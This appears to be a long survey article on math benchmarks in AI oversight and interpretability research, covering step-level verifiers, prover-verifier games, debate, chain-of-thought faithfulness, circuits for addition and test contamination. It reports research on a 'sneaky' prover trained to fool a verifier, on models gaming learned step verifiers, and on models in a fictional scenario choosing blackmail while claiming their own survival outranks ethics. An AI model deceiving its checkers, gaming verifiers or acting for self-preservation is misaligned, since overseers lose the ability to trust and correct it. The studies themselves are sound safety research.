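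Oversight methods are hard to test in the situations they are meant for, because if nobody knows whether a system's answer is right, nobody can tell whether the overseer judged it correctly. Math problems with an answer key avoid this problem. Researchers hide the key from the overseer, which may be a small language model or a person in a hurry, and then use it to score the overseer's judgments. GSM8K's worked solutions and MATH's difficulty levels were also useful.

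### Judging the answer or judging the steps

Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. OpenAI's 2021 verifier used outcome supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, compared the two methods on GSM8K. The team considered reasoning errors behind correct answers more worrying than wrong answers, which a program can easily catch. They therefore reported both final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

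In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A model correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day," multiplied 6 by 2, and got the correct answer, 12.

Final-answer grading marks this solution correct, and an outcome-supervised verifier learns from every line as a good example, including the false one. Under process supervision, annotators look for the first major mistake and label the steps before it correct and everything from there on incorrect. Here they would label only the first step correct, and even the line with the right answer would be marked incorrect. The solution therefore counts toward the trace error but not the final-answer error. The mistake might matter to a child learning from the solution, though not to someone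 who only wants to buy masks.

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision by training a 70-billion-parameter model in two ways. For outcome supervision, they had the model generate solutions and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Each trained model then generated 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a verifier picked one.

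| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome-supervised verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-supervised verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process-supervised verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

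Training on human-written solutions made little difference to the final answers but greatly reduced the number of wrong steps behind them. The paper's abstract gives a more striking figure, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this does not compare the two kinds of supervision. The 14.0% was an earlier result for Google's PaLM, and the 3.4% came from a model trained on human-written solutions and then on solutions chosen by an outcome-supervised verifier. The closest equivalent with a process-supervised verifier had a trace error of 3.8%, which is no different given the noise. Annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 11.4% in the table would be 4.8% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 18.0% if one was enough.

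Unexpectedly, the outcome-supervised verifier's judgments also matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the kind of final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to math, where a wrong step usually spoils the result. The finding carries over only to tasks where bad steps rarely lead to good results. By contrast, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

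### PRM800K and MATH-500

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the same comparison on MATH in 2023. They collected 800,000 step labels, compared with DeepMind's 9,856, and released the set as PRM800K. Labelers rated each step +1, 0 or −1, with 0 for a step that was not wrong but made no progress.

One of the released examples asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model's first two lines only described a plan, and the labeler gave each a 0. In the third, the model wrote that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The labeler gave that line a −1 and stopped there. The model had gone on to answer 320,000, when the right answer is 40,000. The step labels show which line contains the error, while an outcome label would have shown only that something in the solution was wrong.

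OpenAI's system solved 78% of a 500-problem subset of the MATH test when a process-supervised verifier chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. Process supervision led to clearly more correct final answers than outcome supervision, whereas an earlier study on GSM8K had found little difference. MATH's harder problems may explain the contrast, since in the Minerva solutions that Google's team read, correct answers with wrong reasoning were more common at MATH's hardest level. But OpenAI also had about 80 times as many labels as the GSM8K study, and the two studies do not show how much each factor contributed.

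OpenAI wanted more training problems, so it moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into its training set and kept a random 500 for testing. Other researchers adopted this subset, now called MATH-500. It takes less compute to run than the full test but is less precise. At a score of 78%, the standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 0.6 on all 5,000 problems. The change also made the full test unusable for any model trained on PRM800K, because that dataset includes solutions to many of the test problems.

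### Checking steps outside math

Process supervision assumes that someone can judge each step of a solution, and even in math this is expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes expert labels like those in PRM800K as costly and hard to collect in large numbers, and many projects after PRM800K replaced them with estimates. The usual method is to take a partial solution, have a model finish it many times, and rate the latest step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 8 of 10 do, the step is probably sound. This method needs no human labelers, but it does need the correct final answer to each problem, which process supervision had seemed able to do without.

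Applying the method in other fields has required changing what a step label means. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) trained a verifier for medical notes written by a language model. The verifier could give a low score to a line that invented a treatment. An omission, such as the MRI scan missing from one faulty note, doesn't appear in any single line, so the system also scored whether the note covered each medical problem completely. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, likewise judges the whole protocol as well as its steps.

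*PRO-Step* (2026) uses a verifier for systems that look things up as they reason. The verifier checks both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support it. The paper describes research on step verifiers as still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic alone can settle whether a step is right. *VersaPRM* (2025) is a verifier for several subjects. Under its labeling rules, a step was bad if checking it would take extensive effort. This rule is practical for labelers, but it counts correct steps as mistakes when they are hard to check, and overseers of advanced systems will meet many such steps.

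*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, the correctness of a single action is often unclear until its results are known. It adds that a step verifier is itself a learned model, which another model can learn to fool. Similarly, *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model rewarded mainly by a step verifier during training may exploit the verifier's flaws without reasoning any better. The leading training recipes for reasoning models later returned to rewarding correct final answers, which a program can check.

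### Training solutions to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for its final answer made its solutions harder for people to read and check. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on GSM8K-style problems using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. When the reward depended only on a correct answer, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, they became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

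The team's remedy was a game between two models. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether they are correct. The prover receives either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky role, in which it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Training alternates between the two models, so each new verifier learns from the misleading solutions of earlier sneaky provers.

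The prover's reward compares solutions to the same problem. Let s be a solution's verifier score minus the average score in its batch. Then the reward is

- s, if s is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky);
- −s, if s is positive and the solution does not suit the role;
- −1, if s is zero or negative.

A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 in the helpful role and −0.8 in the sneaky role. An unconvincing solution loses a point in either role.

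After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they could judge the model's solutions before training, and the prover was much more accurate than it had been then. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this gap a "legibility tax." They think they may have overestimated it, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. A second model could instead turn rough working into a readable solution.

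The most encouraging finding for oversight is that training against a small model also helped people check solutions. The evidence on deception is weaker because it comes from a pilot study that the team says may be flawed. In that study, contractors caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. The game worked when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and the solutions were hard to read when the two had equal computing power. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor tuning as the cause of these failures.

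Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to deceive, so their study does not assume, as the studies of process supervision do, that a model's errors are honest. Their method still needs an answer key, because the reward depends on whether each solution is correct. They used only one dataset, which they call relatively easy, and did not test whether the readable style carries over to problems without a key.

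### Easy problems as training for hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used MATH's difficulty levels to test whether a verifier trained on easy work could check work too hard for people to check. The team treated levels 1 to 3 as the problems people could supervise, with solutions and answers available. For levels 4 and 5, training could use only the questions. The team trained solvers and verifiers on the easy levels and tested them on MATH-500.

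The verifiers were most useful for choosing among many solutions. In weighted voting, each solution's vote counts in proportion to the verifier's score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%. The same kind of model reached 46.0% with an ordinary majority vote over 256 solutions, so part of the gap may come from the larger number of solutions. With equal numbers of solutions, weighted voting still beat majority voting, by a wider margin on the hard levels.

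Training the solver against the verifier raised a 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 28.8% to 34.0%, but most of the gain came from easy problems. The score rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy levels and from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones. About 260 of the 500 problems are hard, so the gain on them amounts to roughly three more solved problems, which could easily be chance. The step labels in this run were also estimated automatically from final answers, and Sun and colleagues found that these estimates differed substantially from human labels.

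The researchers ran one test outside math, on programming problems. A verifier trained only on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs. For the larger model, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with a single random try to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems solved from 0% to 3% (three of 100 problems). The method transferred to code, although code, like math, can be checked automatically.

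The approach can work on problems that no human can solve only if mistakes on hard problems look enough like mistakes on easy ones. Later evidence is discouraging. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing step verifiers typically fail on math harder than GSM8K and MATH. General-purpose language models did better than these verifiers when researchers asked them to criticize each step.

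### Debate with a weak judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare this method with "consultancy," in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is often in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

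Early debate experiments mostly used a reading test in which the judge could not see the story. This gave the debaters more information than the judge, but not necessarily more skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) added tasks in which the judge and debaters see the same question. The researchers used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and language models played every role, including the judge.

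Only one task was devoted to math. A model wrote 32 Python programs for each GSM8K problem, and the researchers picked one that produced the right answer and one that did not. The judge had to choose between them, so the task also tested the ability to read code. It was one of five "closed" tasks, which also included logic puzzles, hard science questions and general exams.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Consultancy was easy to beat, however, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A better test is to compare debate with letting the judge answer alone. On the reading tasks, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the closed tasks, including math, debate brought little or no benefit. GPT-3.5 improved slightly as a judge (p = 0.037), but one p-value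 just under 0.05 is weak evidence when four judges were tested. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debaters of its own strength.

Debate looked more useful when the stronger model could choose its own side, as it would in practice. On closed tasks, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. A consultant that had chosen wrongly still persuaded the judge about as often as one that had chosen correctly. In a debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected more correct ones.

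Judges' mistakes partly explain why debate did not help more. In a review of 12 failed debates on the logic task, the judge made a logical error in 11. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. Debate therefore relies on a judge who can follow a correct objection. Kenton and colleagues add that they used no human judges and did not train models to debate, and that the models' existing honesty training may have weakened the dishonest side.

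### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Reading a model's chain of thought is a way to supervise it only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The degree to which it does is called faithfulness. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), almost all at Anthropic, tested this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and asking for an answer, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it without relying on the written steps.

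In one algebra question, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its written reasoning to 20%, its answer changed too. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows how much a 175-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning in eight multiple-choice tests. Each of the two sensitivity scores is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

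| Test | Subject | Sensitivity to cuts | Sensitivity to mistakes | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Mixed exams | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Completing a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
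| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC (Challenge) | Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC (Easy) | School science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the math test, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the three science tests. Testing only algebra would have greatly overestimated how much this model relied on its written steps. Logic was an exception to the link between the steps' influence and their effect on accuracy, since the steps influenced the answers but hardly improved them.

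Lanham and colleagues considered two explanations for the high scores in algebra and logic. These subjects may encourage a model to follow its stated argument, or the problems may have been too hard for it to answer without writing out steps. Experiments with models of different sizes support the second explanation. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, where the team could set the difficulty, models relied less on their written steps as they grew larger and as the problems got easier. A model's dependence on its reasoning in a math test is therefore weak evidence about a stronger model, or about the same model on easier problems.

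The way a model reasons also affects how much its answer depends on its stated reasoning. When researchers corrupted the reasoning in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models that split a question into smaller ones changed their answers much more often than models that didn't.

These tests measure whether a model uses its written steps, which is only part of faithfulness. A model could depend on every line and still leave out a consideration that influenced its answer. Lanham and colleagues could not check for this because they had no independent view of the model's internal process. Researchers have continued to use the method on math. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps in solutions to GSM8K, logic and bracket-matching problems, but only for problems the model answered correctly.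 Judging by the addition results, a strong model probably needs its written steps least on those problems.

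## 2023 to 2025: interpretability researchers study how models add

Lanham and colleagues could measure whether a model's answer depended on its written steps, but they could not see the computation that produced the answer. Interpretability researchers try to find that computation. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward network made of thousands of simple units called neurons processes the information at each token. The last layer gives every possible next token a score. Researchers can read all the numbers in between, called activations, but these are unlabeled and far too numerous to examine one by one.

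Arithmetic makes a model's computation easier to study. A prompt such as "226 − 68 =" is only a few tokens long and has one right answer, often a single token. Controlled changes are also easier to make than in most questions about law or medicine. Replacing 25 + 7 with 14 + 18 changes both numbers but leaves the sum at 32, so any part of the network that reacts to the change must be responding to the numbers and not the sum.

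### A small network that adds on a circle

The most complete explanation of how a model adds came from studying a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network only on modular addition. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock.

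The network turned each number into an angle and added the angles. It represented a number a by cos wa and sin wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combined the two numbers using these identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The identities give the cosine and sine of the sum using only the separate numbers. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.87 for 240 degrees, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 210 degrees. The first identity gives a cosine of 0 and the second gives a sine of 1, so the sum is at 90 degrees, or three hours. Taking the remainder doesn't require a separate step, because a full turn brings the angle back to its starting point.

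To choose an answer, the network gave each candidate c a score based on

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc.

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right remainder. On the clock, 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 candidates, the two closest wrong answers score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. The network therefore used five values of k and added the results. The right answer scores 1 for every k, while a wrong answer that scores high for one k usually scores lower for the others.

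Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the network, and it passed stricter tests than most explanations of neural networks have. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas did not change accuracy.

The study also bears on the argument about emergence. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and memorized them early. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. The circle method had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. Accuracy jumped later, as a training penalty on large parameters removed the memorized answers. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed sudden jumps to the scoring rule, and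 here a jump in accuracy also hid gradual change. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they warned that their measures were specific to small networks on one task.

Later work supports that caution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the method as elegant but specific to modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sums. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that generates images. Modular addition has become a standard test, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) still uses 113 numbers and a 30% training split.

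### Addition in general-purpose models

A network trained only on addition may have little in common with one trained on ordinary text. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied four language models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters, mainly the open model GPT-J. They asked a model one question and saved its activations, then asked a second question with different numbers while replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If this moved the model toward the first question's answer, the component carried relevant information.

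In GPT-J, attention carried the numbers and the operation to the last token, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the result. The table shows the share of the feed-forward layers' total effect that came from these later layers at the last token.

| Task | Share of effect |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with numerals | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic with number words | 27.8% |
| Arithmetic, both questions with the same result | 4.4% |
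| Finding a number stated in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Recalling a fact | 4.2% |

The fall from 40.2% to 4.4% suggests that these layers held the result and not the original numbers. The last two rows suggest that the pattern was specific to arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues also listed the 400 neurons in one layer that most influenced each task. The lists for numerals and number words shared half their neurons. The lists for arithmetic and factual recall shared 9% to 10%, about what chance would produce. An explanation of how GPT-J adds is therefore a poor guide to how it recalls that Paris is the capital of France. The explanation doesn't extend far into math either, since GPT-J correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions with three numbers.

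Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied what neurons in the later layers compute by plotting the activity of influential neurons in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, for many pairs of numbers. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another type responds when the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but the neurons' combined boosts give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics," something between a general procedure and a memorized table.

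About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly, and the team matched 91% of them to at least one type of pattern. Switching off the neurons for one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The researchers had defined the patterns by eye, so the 91% depends partly on their choices. When they looked for the cause of wrong answers, they found that the problems the model got wrong fit more patterns than the ones it got right, but the matching neurons gave the right answer a slightly weaker total boost.

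Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a newer Llama, and described a method much closer to the circle. They found that the activations for a number a fit the formula

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activations. The first term grows steadily with a, while each cosine and sine pair completes a circle every T numbers. A line and one circle together trace a spiral, or helix. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

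To test whether GPT-J used this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for a number with the fitted helix. For addition, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activations, and did worse than a generic statistical summary of the same size. The helix describes addition well but is incomplete for other operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, but they suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network.

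The two explanations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a pattern with period 2, which fits either explanation. Nikankin and colleagues consider the circular patterns part of a larger mix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that models may combine several methods. The difference still matters because a general procedure should work on any numbers, while a collection of patterns can fail unpredictably. GPT-J correctly added two numbers below 100 only 80.5% of the time, so it was not reliably carrying out a general procedure. Both teams studied models that read a number such as 226 as one token, and a model that reads each digit separately would need additional steps.

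### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million "features" stand in for the neurons of the feed-forward layers. A feature often responds to one recognizable concept. The researchers traced how features influenced one another for a particular prompt, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

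When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at the same time. One path estimates the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which works like an entry in a memorized addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the correct answer.

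The researchers then asked Claude how it had found the answer. Claude described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when the researchers traced how Claude had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths and no carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Its training text includes many explanations by people who carry the 1, and it can imitate them without access to its own method. A teacher would accept Claude's explanation because the method it describes is valid and gives the right answer. Checking that an explanation is sound therefore does not show that it describes what the model did.

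This example is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because Claude explained its method after answering, when the explanation could no longer affect the answer. If it had written down the 15 and the carried 1 first, it could have used them to produce the 95. The example is also not evidence of lying, because nothing in the analysis suggests that Claude knew its real method and hid it.

The feature for endings in 6 and 9 was also active in prompts that don't look like math, although each of these uses still involved adding. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of publication. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

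The study also examined tasks other than addition. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas activated before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it," features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and changing them changed the rhyme. In a medical question, features for a pregnancy complication that the prompt never named led Claude to ask about the complication's symptoms. The researchers also studied how Claude avoids making up answers about people it doesn't recognize.

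These cases show that interpretability methods can work outside math, but they don't show how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They found signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

### Which sentences steer a long solution

The arithmetic studies explain how a model produces a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore analyzed whole sentences. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, on ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

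To measure a sentence's influence, they had the model rewrite the rest of the solution 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first group, they kept the attempts in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They then compared the final answers in the two groups using a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

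importance = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of attempts without the sentence that give answer x, and Q(x) is the share with it. If the sentence makes no difference, the result is 0. If it raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90%, and all the other attempts give the same wrong answer, the result is about 0.51.

Calculations made up a third of the sentences, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Attempts that continued from that sentence reached the right answer much more often.

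Lanham and colleagues' method, which cuts the reasoning short, makes the thirteenth sentence appear to have no effect because the model has not yet done the conversion. Across all 20 solutions, this method makes calculations look most important. Bogdan and colleagues' method traces importance to the decision that led to a calculation, so it is more useful for finding where a solution changed course.

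The planning result also appeared in a smaller Llama model on the same ten problems. Two further methods, based on attention between sentences, gave broadly similar results but correlated with the first method at only about 0.2. The researchers call the work preliminary. The results are also limited to problems at the edge of the model's ability, because hardly any sentence can change the answer to a problem the model solves every time.

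### Do the findings carry over to other reasoning?

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied one of the attention-based methods to solutions from both MATH and MMLU, and found that many influential sentences planned or reflected on the reasoning. The sentence categories may need to change outside math. Bogdan and colleagues defined theirs for solving math problems, while those in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) include stating a legal conclusion as well as doing a calculation.

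The most direct test came from some of the same researchers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The measure from the math study gave similar scores to every type of sentence in this scenario. That measure can fail when a model repeats a deleted idea later, so Macar and colleagues created a stricter one that counts only attempts where the idea never returns. With the stricter measure, planning sentences again stood out, which had been the main finding in math.

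The blackmail scenario, unlike a math problem, also raised the question of whether a model's stated motives affect its decisions. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival took priority over ethics, but these sentences had almost no effect on the decision, with scores between 0.001 and 0.003. The models usually dropped the idea after one to four rewrites. Macar and colleagues think such statements may justify a decision more than they cause it. Someone monitoring the models who believed these statements would probably misunderstand why the models chose blackmail.

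The team also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point sometimes eliminated it. In Lanham and colleagues' algebra test, inserted mistakes changed about half of the answers. The models and edits differ too much for a direct comparison, but a researcher who had tested only algebra would have had little reason to expect edits to have so little effect.

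Another experiment used 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint, but that never mentioned it, and gave the model longer and longer portions of that reasoning without the hint. The model's preference for the wrong answer usually grew gradually, with no single decisive sentence. A search for a few influential sentences, which suits a math solution, could miss this kind of bias. The team also studied résumé screening, which has no right answer, by measuring how each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview.

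*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a flaw in studies that corrupt a model's reasoning. The flaw appeared first in arithmetic and then in a set of 150 commonsense questions. The smaller of two models answered 82% of the commonsense questions correctly when given a sound chain of thought, but only 10% when the chain ended in a conflicting answer. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning just before the final answer but left the answer itself in place, accuracy was 83%. The model was mostly following the answer at the end of the text, so some earlier experiments may have measured copying instead of reasoning.

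### The argument over realistic tasks

There appears to be no published count of how much interpretability research uses math, so any claim that math dominates the field is an impression. Some researchers argue that math is unsuitable for studying misbehavior. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a paper on models that reason in internal numbers instead of text, argues that GSM8K and similar tests "lack ecological validity" for studying misalignment, because a deployed system has little reason to hide a calculation. The paper instead uses 12,000 short stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral course of action. The objection is fair when GSM8K is used to study deception, but it does not apply to using arithmetic to find out how a network computes.

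Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, later argued for moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had made this change. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for problems researchers cannot yet study directly. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

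*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers wanted to suppress this in future models and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best available substitutes for them. They could not have used a small network trained on addition, because they needed a model that already showed the behavior strongly.

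Critics replied that realistic tasks can also mislead researchers. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but warns that the more researchers optimize for a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift from the goal it stands for. OpenAI's 2021 verifier had a similar problem in longer searches. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers judge a method by how well it changes a model's behavior, they stop asking whether they understand the model. A reader's reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that nobody could have planned the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories.

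Modular addition supports some of this criticism, because Nanda and colleagues could test every part of their explanation against known mathematics. No comparable standard exists for a model's decision to blackmail someone. Researchers can reasonably use arithmetic to check whether a method gives true explanations at all, then test it again on the behavior that matters, as Macar and colleagues did when their measure from the math study stopped working.

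## 2023 to 2026: new and reworded problems test for memorized answers

A model can also give a right answer because it has seen the problem before, and then its score is poor evidence that it can reason. GPT-4 raised a mild form of this doubt because its training data included some of the training problems from GSM8K and MATH. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had added them to improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

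This broke no rule, because these problems are separate from the test and anyone may train on them. But it made GPT-4's score of 92.0% on GSM8K harder to compare with those of other models, such as Minerva's 58.8%. OpenAI advised readers to place GPT-4's score between a result from prompting alone and one from full training for the benchmark.

Training on the test problems is more serious, and it can happen by accident when developers collect web pages that quote the test. Training on synthetic problems that closely resemble the test is harder to classify. In 2023, Microsoft researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate TinyGSM, a dataset of 12.3 million problems in the style of GSM8K. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this dataset scored 81.5% on GSM8K when paired with a verifier of the same size. The team checked the synthetic problems for wording that overlapped with the test, but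 even a check that finds no overlap can't show how well such a model would do on less familiar kinds of problems.

### Three ways to look for contamination

A developer can search its own training data for test problems. OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character strings from each test problem, and counted the problem as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training data. In a sample of 1,000 GSM8K problems, about 1% were contaminated by this measure.

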